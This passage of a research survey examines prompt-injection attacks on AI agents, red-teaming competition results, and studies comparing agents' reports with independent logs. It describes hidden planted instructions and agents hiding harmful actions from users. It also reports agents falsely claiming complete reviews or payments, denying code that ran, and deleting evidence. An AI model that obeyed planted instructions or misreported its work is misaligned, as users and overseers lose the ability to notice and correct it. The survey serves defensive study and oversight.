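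The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that contained instructions for AI systems. On nine of them, the instructions were hidden in code comments, metadata or invisibly styled text. One, meant for agents that can make payments, specified a PayPal transfer of $5,000. Another included a note that human readers could ignore the section, presumably to reassure anyone who inspected the code. The instructions on the tenth page, which aimed to delete files, were visible to human readers.

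Some of Forcepoint's examples look more like jokes than crimes. One hidden instruction was to write a poem about corn, and another was to insert the word "cows" repeatedly into summaries. Sewani takes the reuse of the same wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Website owners copying a popular prank from one another could produce the same pattern, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of its cases. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two companies' reports and notes that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint doesn't say how many pages it examined, so its ten examples can't be used to calculate a rate.

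### How the cases came to light

Hardly any of these cases came to light because a user noticed something wrong. Korman was testing the log, Radware and Check Point were looking for weaknesses, and Cato had AI agents generate and try out malicious prompts. One working demonstration proves that a failure is possible. The vendors evidently agreed that these failures were possible, since they changed their products.

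A demonstration provides much less evidence of how often the failure happens. Researchers choose a promising target and adjust their attempts until one succeeds. Radware's first several attempts failed, for example. A company can't learn from an account of the final version how many of its own employees' sessions went wrong. In controlled experiments, researchers can at least count the failed attempts along with the successful ones.

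Incidents that nobody notices are missing from the record, and well-concealed ones are more likely to go unnoticed. In Radware's announcement about ShadowLeak, its chief technology officer, David Aviv, said that victims would have had no way of knowing about the theft. A lack of customer complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody stole anything. Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak deserves more weight because the company can search records on its own servers, but outsiders can't repeat the search.

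Public collections of incidents don't solve the problem, because they depend on what somebody has already reported. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that compiles its entries from news articles. Its entry on the Copilot log fault, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, classifies the fault as an incident but states that the coverage describes no specific harm. The monitor also attaches AI-generated notes to the articles, and one of these states that the fault caused actual harm. A researcher who used the monitor to count harmful failures could include or exclude this one depending on which note they read. The entry lists only articles from the week after Korman published, and does not include Bargury's talk in August 2024.

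## Experiments with instructions planted in retrieved content

Researchers who plant instructions in retrieved content can check both whether an agent carried them out and whether its final reply revealed that it had. Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that earlier research largely ignored the reply.

### Why a count of completed actions is not enough

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is among the best known of the earlier tests. An agent works through everyday tasks with simulated tools, and some of the tool results contain a planted instruction. Software checks whether the agent carried out the instruction. This check is easy to run and consistent, but it covers only what the agent did.

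Suppose an instruction hidden in an invoice makes an agent send $200 to a stranger. If the agent's final reply mentions the payment, the user can ring the bank that afternoon. If the reply contains only the summary the user asked for, the user may not find out until the next statement arrives. AgentDojo would count one success in either case. Two models with the same attack success rate could therefore differ in how often their users find out from the reply, and the rates would not show it. A researcher who had kept the final replies could grade them for this in a new experiment.

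In an earlier public competition, Gray Swan (2025) collected 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded, but participants didn't have to hide anything from the user. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!* separates successful injections that the user could detect from the final reply from those that left no trace in it, and finds both kinds.

### The 2026 competition

The deadline email example comes from a competition that did check the replies. Gray Swan, which sells security testing and monitoring for AI systems, reported the results in March 2026. It had designed the competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that the competition used human attackers because real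 adversaries keep inventing new methods, so testing against a fixed set of known attacks soon makes models look safer than they are.

Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by writing text for AI agents to retrieve. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email or smart-home controls, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

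The organisers graded attempts with two checks. In the action check, software compared the agent's tool calls, file changes or clicks with the harmful action the participant was supposed to cause. In the reply check, a language model scored the agent's last turn against criteria written for that scenario, such as whether the agent revealed any awareness of the planted instruction. An attempt had to pass every check its scenario used. Dziemian describes both the harmful action and its concealment as conditions of success, but some scenarios used only one check, so the 8,648 successes probably include some in which the agent did not do both.

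Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro across 37 scenarios, not counting four from a pilot round. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

| Type of agent | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

The order in the table does not hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more vulnerable in computer use, where 16.2% of attack attempts succeeded, than in tool use, where 8.9% did. Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable in computer use. The lower rate for coding may be due more to the test's design than to coding itself. The organisers built the coding scenarios on transcripts of real sessions, whereas language models simulated parts of the others, and the organisers suspect that the real transcripts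 were more like the material developers use for safety training.

### Separating the action from the reply

Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the planted action in about 16% of attempts. In about 53% of those cases, its reply also passed the reply check. Multiplying the two figures gives the overall rate:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085, or 8.5%

Opus 4.5 rarely acted at all, and only about 24% of the actions it did take passed the reply check. Dividing its overall rate by this share gives the proportion of attempts in which it acted:

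0.005 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.02, or 2%

Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, so the model took the harmful action roughly 250 times and passed the reply check in about 60 of those cases. The next table applies the same division to two smaller Claude models. The results are approximate, partly because some scenarios had only one check.

| Model | Attempts in which it acted | Share of those that passed the reply check | Overall success rate |
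|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.1% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.1% | 24% | 0.5% |

By overall rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5. A test that counted only actions would have put the ratio at about eight, and the rest of the gap comes from differences in the models' replies.

The replies matter even more within the Claude family. Opus 4.5 acted on planted instructions about two-thirds as often as Haiku 4.5, but its overall rate is well under half of Haiku 4.5's. The larger part of that improvement came from replies that failed to satisfy the attacker. A developer would therefore need the figures for actions to judge whether a new model was harder to hijack, and the figures for replies to judge what users could find out.

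A model that is good at one of these isn't necessarily good at the other. Among the models that seldom took the harmful action, the share of those actions that passed the reply check ranged from 24% to 46%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to attack than Nova 1 Premier, but its actions passed the reply check more often (38% against 33%).

### What the reply check measured

The grading criteria don't show that users would have found out about the other 47% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions. In one coding scenario, an agent that carried out the planted instruction but sounded slightly unsure about it earned only a middling score, although few users would take a hesitant tone as a warning. Another scenario required the agent to justify a destructive command as useful maintenance. An agent that ran the command without giving a reason received a failing score, even though its user might have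 learned very little.

A reply could also mention the action openly and still pass. The grading model gave its highest scores to agents that presented the harmful command as a helpful step. The user would then know that a command had run, but not that it was destructive or that a stranger had asked for it. Such a reply differs from the unreported actions discussed so far because it discloses the action but gives a false account of it. A user might reasonably be less suspicious of it than of a reply that left the command out.

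The 53% therefore includes both silence and misleading explanations, and the 47% includes both real disclosures and replies that were merely unconvincing. Both figures indicate how often attackers got the kind of reply they wanted, but they can't be used to calculate how often users would have noticed.

When a planted instruction fails outright, the agent may have ignored it and finished the task without mentioning it, or it may have warned the user that somebody tampered with an email. The overall attack success rate counts both as resistance. A user who gets no warning won't know to delete the email, and may later open it with an agent that is more likely to follow the instruction.

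The grader was a language model and could make mistakes. It received the conversation without the attacker's text, but it could see the tool calls in the agent's last turn, which many users would not see. Actual users might do better than the grader because they know, for example, which emails they were expecting, or worse because they may skim past a plain admission in the last line of a long reply.

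### How far the results apply outside the competition

Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The organisers had also asked some providers to switch off the filters they normally run alongside their models. The organisers therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance, though models could be more vulnerable to attacks spread over several steps.

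Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, the step-by-step working that many current models produce before they answer. When the organisers later retried successful attacks against Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without. This small difference in a single model is weak evidence of how reasoning would affect the others. The percentages also cover only whether attacks succeeded, and there is no separate result for the replies.

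The reply figures are hard to apply more widely, mainly because participants were trying to get past the reply check. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 53% is a result of that effort, so it doesn't show how often a hijacked agent would keep quiet if the attacker didn't care about being noticed. That rate might well be lower, but it probably wouldn't be close to zero, since the coding reports in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* left out most actions even though no attacker was involved.

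Participants also chose where to spend their time, and the 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts. They could reuse any method that worked, so thousands of attempts may contain far fewer independent ideas. The 95% confidence interval for tool use, 4.68% to 4.96%, is surely too narrow if it was calculated as if each attempt were independent. Opus 4.5's 24% is even less certain, because it is based on roughly 250 actions and could partly reflect the habits of a few people.

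Uneven effort doesn't seem to explain the ranking of the models, however, because the more vulnerable ones had not attracted more participants. The organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model, and Opus 4.5 again did best, with 2.5% succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the worst model in the competition by a wide margin, but in the rerun 45% of the attacks worked on it, compared with 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. So the order at the top is fairly secure, but the size of the gaps between models depends heavily on which attacks are used.

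The rerun also showed that one trial per attack is not enough, because many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them against the same model they had beaten before. The few that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses could therefore do well by preparing attacks against the strongest one.

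Dziemian argues that even a rate of 0.5% is serious, because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But 0.5% is the rate per deliberate attack, and planted instructions are rare on the public web. The argument is stronger for email, where an attacker can send the same message to many people. If an attacker reached a thousand inboxes, each with an assistant running Opus 4.5, and the competition's rates held, about 20 assistants would take the harmful action, and about five of those would also give a reply that passed the check. The true numbers would probably be lower, because the attacker could not adapt the message to each conversation.

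Some of the organisations involved had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models did best. Gray Swan sells protection against the attacks it was measuring. But both government institutes commented on the scoring, and CAISI contributed to the methods of analysis. Gray Swan gave the institutes the full data, so they can test its conclusions.

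### Results for newer models

The models in the competition are now several generations old. Gray Swan planned further rounds every quarter, and Anthropic publishes results based on them in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 (since succeeded by version 5.2) gives the September 2026 results, which cover 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked well across different models. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

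An earlier comparison, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 from July, included OpenAI's models and used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The most capable version of GPT-5.6 failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. The figure for Opus 5 was 4.8% in a September version of the test, which had more attacks and scenarios and a different arrangement of safeguards. The same model's rate more than doubled in about five weeks, which is a good reason not to compare rates across different versions of a test.

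The gap between tests can be much larger than that. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then ran it against Fable 5.1 in the same scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 57% of its attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to have such an advantage. When Anthropic's detectors for planted instructions were switched on, the attacker succeeded in 13% of its attempts, but still at least once in 36 scenarios.

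Without the detectors, all of the successful attacks were on requests answered by Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests block something sent to Fable 5.1, its software can pass the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. It did this for about 64% of the requests in that test, and the attacker never succeeded against the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. If a log recorded only the model the user chose, an auditor investigating one of these attacks would identify the wrong model.

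The best result came from agents that use a web browser. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded when Anthropic combined its detectors with a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. Even if the attempts were fully independent, zero successes in 1,100 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

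None of these rates measures how often the model told the user what it had done. Anthropic defines robustness by how often an attacker can get the model to follow a planted instruction. The attacks come from competitions that rewarded concealment, but the published rates don't distinguish actions the final reply revealed from actions it hid. The successful attacks behind Fable 5.1's 1.0% rate could all have been hidden from the user, or hardly any of them. The comparison figures for Gemini and GPT models have the same limitation.

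OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also measure whether attacks succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly in the chat and higher ones for attacks that come through tools and outside content. An agent reading a stranger's email faces the second kind, and its user would still need to know what the agent's reply revealed after a successful attack.

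Anthropic does measure disclosure in a related case with no attacker. In some coding tests, the answers had leaked into the agent's working environment, and Anthropic checked whether the model used them without telling the user. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, did so about as often as earlier models but much less often than Opus 5. A similar check could be added to tests with planted instructions, since their transcripts already include the agent's final reply.

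## Experiments that compare an agent's report with an independent record

Participants in the 2026 competition could win money by getting misleading replies out of agents. Agents also omit important events from their reports when nobody has planted an instruction to do so. To measure these omissions, researchers need a record of the run that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

### A planted file and an outside monitor

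A team in Beijing set up such a record for *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (October 2026). The experiment relies on the way the programming language Python finds standard components, such as the xml module: it may search the folder it is working in before the official library. An attacker can therefore leave a file called xml.py in that folder for Python to load. The file runs the attacker's code and then passes control to the real module, so the program works as usual. The file contains no text addressed to an AI system, so this is not prompt injection, and a detector for planted instructions would find nothing.

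Each agent received a one-sentence request to process some data in a folder that contained a planted file. The file's code only wrote a harmless marker to the disk. The file stood in for a module that programmers usually load by name in half of the trials, and for one that other libraries load in the background in the other half, so an agent could run the code without mentioning the module. The researchers ran 15 models three times in each condition, for a total of 90 trials. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file that appeared, changed, moved or disappeared. The researchers counted the code as having run only if the monitor's record and the agent's command history agreed.

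The code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. It ran in 23 of the 45 in which programs load the module by name, and in 39 of the 45 in which the module loads in the background. In 45 of the 62 trials, it ran again at a later step. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that didn't run the code in any of its six trials. It never expressed concern about the file, but it always ran Python from a different folder.

In 49 of the 62 trials, the final report did not mention the security problem. Three of the other 13 reports denied that the code had run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials. At most 10 of the 62 users would have received an accurate warning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that reports on ordinary coding work also leave out most actions. But few of those actions matter as much as the one in these trials, which ran code from an unknown source with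 the same access to files as the user's own program.

Six trials per model are too few to rank the models. The overall share of silent reports was 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 87% if the trials are independent. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because each model contributed several trials. All of the agents used the same minimal software, mini-swe-agent, with its default instructions and no network access. A commercial coding product might include instructions to report anything suspicious, which could change the results considerably. One strength of the study is that fixed rules and human coders classified the reports, with no language model involved.

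### What the agents had noticed

In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent wrote something while working that showed it was aware of a risk. In 28 of them, it explicitly recognised that the planted file was replacing the real module. Only 13 reports mentioned the problem, so in at least 33 trials the agent noticed something and left it out of its report. A supervisor who read the whole trace would have found a hint in about three-quarters of the trials, compared with about a fifth for someone who read only the report.

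The evidence for what looks like concealment here is fairly weak. The researchers defined awareness broadly, including remarks that the file wrote something to the disk when loaded, speculation that the task was a test, and anything the agent wrote after the code had run. An agent could notice the odd file, treat it as a quirk of the project and return to the data, which was all the user had asked about. The 16 trials without any such remark are just as hard to interpret, because some models show less of their reasoning than others.

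Noticing the file did not reliably stop the code either. Agents read the planted file before any trigger in 80 trials, and the code still ran in 59. It ran less often when the agent explained the mechanism in time (10 of 29 trials) than when it did not (52 of 61). In three of those 10 trials, the agent first triggered the code in a deliberate test. One agent, running Gemini 3.8 Flash, isolated its Python runs at first but later loaded the file on purpose to check its theory.

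### What the workspace hides

A developer who ignored the agent's report and inspected the folder instead would have been misled in 10 of the 62 trials, because the agent had deleted the marker (six trials) or overwritten it (four). GPT-5.6 Luna did each once, overwriting the marker with a summary of its task. The agents may simply have been tidying up. The opposite error was possible in one trial, where the planted code never ran but the agent happened to save its own report in the marker's location.

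A simpler check based only on the marker gave the same result as the full audit in 89 of 90 trials. It presumably used the monitor's history of the marker, since checking only the final folder would have missed at least the six deletions. An empty folder can mean that the agent avoided the code or that it ran the code and cleaned up afterwards, and only a record made at the time can show which happened. This would be even harder to determine in a real attack, because attackers have no reason to leave a marker.

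### Data the agent collected but did not mention

Agents also take in data that the task doesn't require. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) built 1,182 tasks around invented records and decided in advance what data each task needed. In one task, a user asks for two of a patient's laboratory results. The agent can request only those two fields or use an asterisk to request the whole record, which includes the patient's home address and national identity number. For each task, software then compared what the tools returned with a list of sensitive items that the task didn't need.

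All ten models collected some of these items, at rates ranging from 6.8% of tasks for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. In nearly two-thirds of Sonnet 4's cases, the answer contained none of the extra sensitive information, so the user could not tell from it that the agent had collected any. Leaving this information out is partly desirable, since a reply about blood sugar should not include an identity number. The agent could have said that it had opened the full record without repeating the contents, but the benchmark did not test for that, so it is better evidence of how much agents collect than of how candidly they report it.

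Users could ask the agent afterwards what it had opened. The researchers tested this by switching off the tools and asking a pointed question about the sensitive fact. Sonnet 4 revealed the fact in most of the cases where its first answer had left it out. However, in 11.9% of all tasks, it revealed the fact even though the software had detected no unneeded data in its tool results. Its answers are therefore poor evidence of what it had opened. In the patient example, the asterisk in the tool call would show this, but OpenTelemetry leaves tool arguments out of the log by default.

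The models in this test are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. GPT-4o decided whether each answer revealed a sensitive fact, and people reviewed the ambiguous cases. The finding about collection doesn't depend on that grader, because it comes from matching the tool results against the list.

### A rule the customer needed to know

An agent's omission can harm a user before the agent acts, while the user is deciding what to approve. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted to cancel one item, a garden hose, from a pending order. The shop could cancel only whole orders. One agent explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. A second agent, which had to write down private thoughts before each step, asked the customer to confirm the reason for cancelling without mentioning the rule, and the customer confirmed.

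Both agents had access to the rule through the shop's policies, but the second may have overlooked it, since the private thought published with the example doesn't mention it either. The result for the customer is the same, and it exposes a weakness in the confirmation requests that Google and Meta use as safeguards, because users can't meaningfully approve an action without knowing what it will do.

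To test whether such omissions cause mistakes, Li and colleagues paired 214 failed conversations with successful attempts at the same tasks. In each failed conversation, they took the agent's last reply to the user before it first changed an order or booking, and added the information that only the successful agent had disclosed. This corrected 11.7% of the agents' wrong first changes. Lengthening the reply without adding that information corrected 6.1%. The missing information was most often a rule or limit, or a correction of a customer's mistaken belief about the order.

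The effect on the final outcome was much smaller. About 20% of the failed conversations ended successfully after the researchers added the information, compared with 19% after they added extra text without it. Better disclosure at one point therefore fixed some wrong actions, but the agents often failed later for other reasons. The experiment used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both now old models, and a language model played the customer.

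### Claims of work the agent did not do

An agent's report can leave out actions the agent took, or claim work that never happened. A supervisor finds the omissions by looking for entries in the record that are missing from the report, and finds the false claims by looking for statements in the report that nothing in the record supports.

Smyth and colleagues designed OverclaimBench to find false claims. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of 100 files or a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and asked the agents to describe how they had scoped the review. Each of the eight proprietary models could have fitted all of a task's files in its context window. Across all 1,140 runs, however, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9%. The agent's account was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete reviews. It claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of the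 incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in 27.5%. In the remaining fifth, the agent admitted the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Some reports clearly disclosed what the agent had not read. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told its user that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the main gap was the 113 unread proofs in one folder.

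The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but they had warned their users, who could ask for the rest of the review.

In a second experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required the agents to delegate part of the reading to subagents or forbade it. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but raised the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading from 81% to 94%. Because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports still fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%.

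The 67.9% is not a rate for ordinary reviews, because the researchers chose large, scattered collections of files after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem. However, they ran the eight proprietary models in the companies' own coding products, which makes the results more realistic than those from minimal software. Claude Opus 4.8 classified each incomplete report by whether it claimed full coverage, admitted the gap or ignored it. When it judged each report eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. This rules out much random error, but the grader could still have made the same mistake each time.

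*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes similar cases in everyday office work. The Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave three unnamed models 12 tasks that involved no attacker. One agent clicked a "Pay" button on a flight-booking site and reported a message confirming the payment, although it had not looked at the page again and the payment form was still open. It then added two flights to the user's calendar and told the user the booking was complete. Another agent wrote in a welcome email that the staff handbook was attached, when it had attached nothing.

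A third agent was handling a refund for a customer whose account carried an internal risk warning. The agent noted that it must not reveal the warning, but then included it in a message to the customer and falsely reported withholding it. A supervisor who trusted the report would have had no reason to open the message.

Baek and colleagues give no rate for these mismatches, so the cases show only that they happen. Each institute built its own version of the test, and on the six Singaporean tasks the best model completed 58% of runs fully correctly and safely in Singapore's version but only 35% in Korea's. Any rate measured with a single piece of agent software, including the Beijing study's, could shift by as much with different software.

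The model that graded the runs agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of the criteria they checked in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. In one disagreement, an agent was supposed to summarise a set of project issues and remove the sensitive data, but it read only the issues' titles. The grader credited the agent with protecting the data, while the human reviewer decided that the run had not tested whether it would.

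### Who writes the record

Checking whether an agent's claim is false requires a complete record, because an accurate report of a tool call will look false if the log is missing that call. Smyth and colleagues used transcripts from the agents' own software, supplemented with the records of any subagents. This is a reasonable choice, but the software that runs an agent can also lose records.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a loss in SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model requests several at once, the program rejects the whole reply, asks for a single call and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent had refused these calls, so none of them ran, but the logs gave no sign that anything was missing. Across the five programs tested,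 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

They also examined the code of 16 systems for running agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the system itself. Some software protects its log with a cryptographic seal that reveals later changes. To test whether a seal would also expose a log that was false from the start, the researchers made one program leave a reply out of its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The seal passed as valid in all 28, because it shows only that nobody has edited the log since the software wrote it.

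Careful reading doesn't solve the problem. The researchers changed one detail in each of 115 logs, then asked three language models and a panel of people whether the logs had been altered.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

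Gemini found the most changes, but it also wrongly flagged two in five of the untouched logs. The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model could not pick them out even with the original log for comparison. Cruder changes would presumably be easier to catch.

Dai and colleagues then added a second record that the agent's software could not write to. It captured every message between the software and the model, and every process and file change on the machine. A program compared this record with the log to find anything the log had left out or added. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. It also reported the calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

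Recording both the messages and the machine's processes matters when the software misleads the model too. In one experiment, the software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The message record then contained the false result, and an agent could have repeated it to the user while accurately reporting what it had seen. The process record still showed the failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

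The second record also has gaps. It doesn't capture the full text of a run's last tool result, which never goes back to the model, and it depends on the operator being honest. A supervisor can check the operator against the model provider's copies, which in this experiment matched the second record for all 708 calls. The tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes. They compared the record only with the software's log, so a supervisor would still have to compare it with the agent's final reply.

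Privacy is probably a bigger obstacle to keeping an independent record than speed. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Agents* that checking each action before it runs and keeping a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A full copy of what passes between the software and the model, however, would include every email the agent reads. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that an audit based on self-reported logs doesn't count as evidence, but it acknowledges the tension with privacy and recommends protecting only the records that an audit depends on.

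## Studies of real coding sessions

Researchers designed most of these experiments to expose failures, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday work. Logs of real coding sessions let researchers examine reports that agents wrote during ordinary work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of these logs, which now holds almost 18,000 sessions. The sessions come from developers who installed a logging tool and chose to publish the results. The logs include the developers' prompts, the agents' messages and every tool call.

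### How much of the log a report covers

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* used an earlier release with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its report and had a language model split it into separate claims. They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using fixed rules where possible and a model for the rest. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

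omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

Mean omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, and the median was 0.949.

A session of typical size has 59 actions and a report that makes four claims. If three of the claims match different actions, omission is 1 − 3/59, or 0.949. If all four do, it is 1 − 4/59, or 0.932, the lowest possible with four claims. To bring omission down to one half, the agent would have to make at least 30 claims, and few developers would want a report that long.

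The matching rules also push the figure up. When a claim named a file, the rules matched it only to the first log entry for that file. Suppose an agent opens login.py, edits it six times and reports that it had rewritten the file. The reader knows what happened, but the measure counts one action as reported and six as omitted.

None of this shows whether agents hid important steps, which would require separate figures for different kinds of action. The researchers sorted the actions into six types, including file reads, network requests and edits, but they give no omission rate for any of them. They also counted 1,148 commands that are hard to undo, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions, but don't say how many of these the reports mentioned. An agent that left out fifty file searches could get the same score as one that left out forty-nine searches and the deletion of a folder. Since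 the claims are already matched to actions, a breakdown by type should be fairly easy to add.

To test how much of the log a reader could rebuild, the researchers also gave a model the report alone and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. The model's average F1 score, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of logged actions that it listed, was 0.202. The researchers describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log.

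This score also depends heavily on length. If the model lists four actions for a log of 59 and gets them all right, it scores only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.127. The instructions barred the model from adding actions that the report didn't imply, so long sessions were almost certain to score badly. Even a perfect score would mean only that the reader knew how many files the agent had read, not which ones.

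In the 2,327 sessions where this was possible, the study also compared the agent's report with both the log and the plan the agent had stated beforehand. When agents followed their plans, the order of actions in the report resembled the order in the log. The further they departed from their plans, the more the report resembled the plan instead, and differences in length did not explain this. A developer who had approved the plan could easily conclude from such a report that the agent had carried it out. The comparison is coarse, because it uses only types of action and most reports make few claims.

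The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so incomplete reports were also a weak warning sign.

### Whether the missing information matters

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, a laboratory study by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026), came closer to measuring importance. The researchers had agents work on 37 real software issues and wrote 4,799 questions about what happened, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. A model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly when it read the full record, and 52.0% when it read only the agents' reports.

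Many of these questions could have been trivial, so two other models judged whether the answers to a sample of 200 would help a supervisor make decisions. On the 125 questions that both models considered relevant, the reader scored 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record. If the two models judged relevance much as a real supervisor would, the agents left out useful information as well as routine steps. In one task, an agent discovered that a password change could cause a server error for some users when they next connected from another device, but its progress reports did not convey this.

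The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, but a developer who doesn't know about the server error has no reason to ask about it.

Human annotators also examined a sample of the facts that the reader could not recover from the reports. They judged that the reports mentioned more than half of these facts, but without enough detail to answer the question. In the 5,851-session study, a vague mention can count as covering an action in full. Its omission figure may therefore understate how much readers fail to learn, even though the matching rules inflate it in other ways.

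### A model that credited the agent too readily

The 5,851-session study also examined how many of the agents' claims the logs supported. A model judged the claims, and 99 of them were then coded by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model rated 66 of the 99 as supported, but the hand coding rated only 36 as supported. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model rated the claim as supported and the hand coding did not.

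One agent reported that all tests passed, although its commands had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no push.

After this check, the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support, and published the number as a probable lower bound. The same model had also made about half of the matches behind the omission figure of 0.906. The researchers argue that a lenient model could only increase the number of actions counted as reported, so true omission would be even higher. That is a fair point about leniency, but it doesn't offset the rule that each claim can match only one action, so the figure is best read as a description of how short the reports are.

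### Problems that developers complained about

Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). They looked for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, rather than comparing reports with logs. A model extracted these episodes and a second pass removed the poorly supported ones, which left 16,118. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of a sample.

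| Form of problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Breaking a developer's explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.6% |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosing the project or system | 11.6% |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Issuing malformed commands or tool calls | 2.9% |

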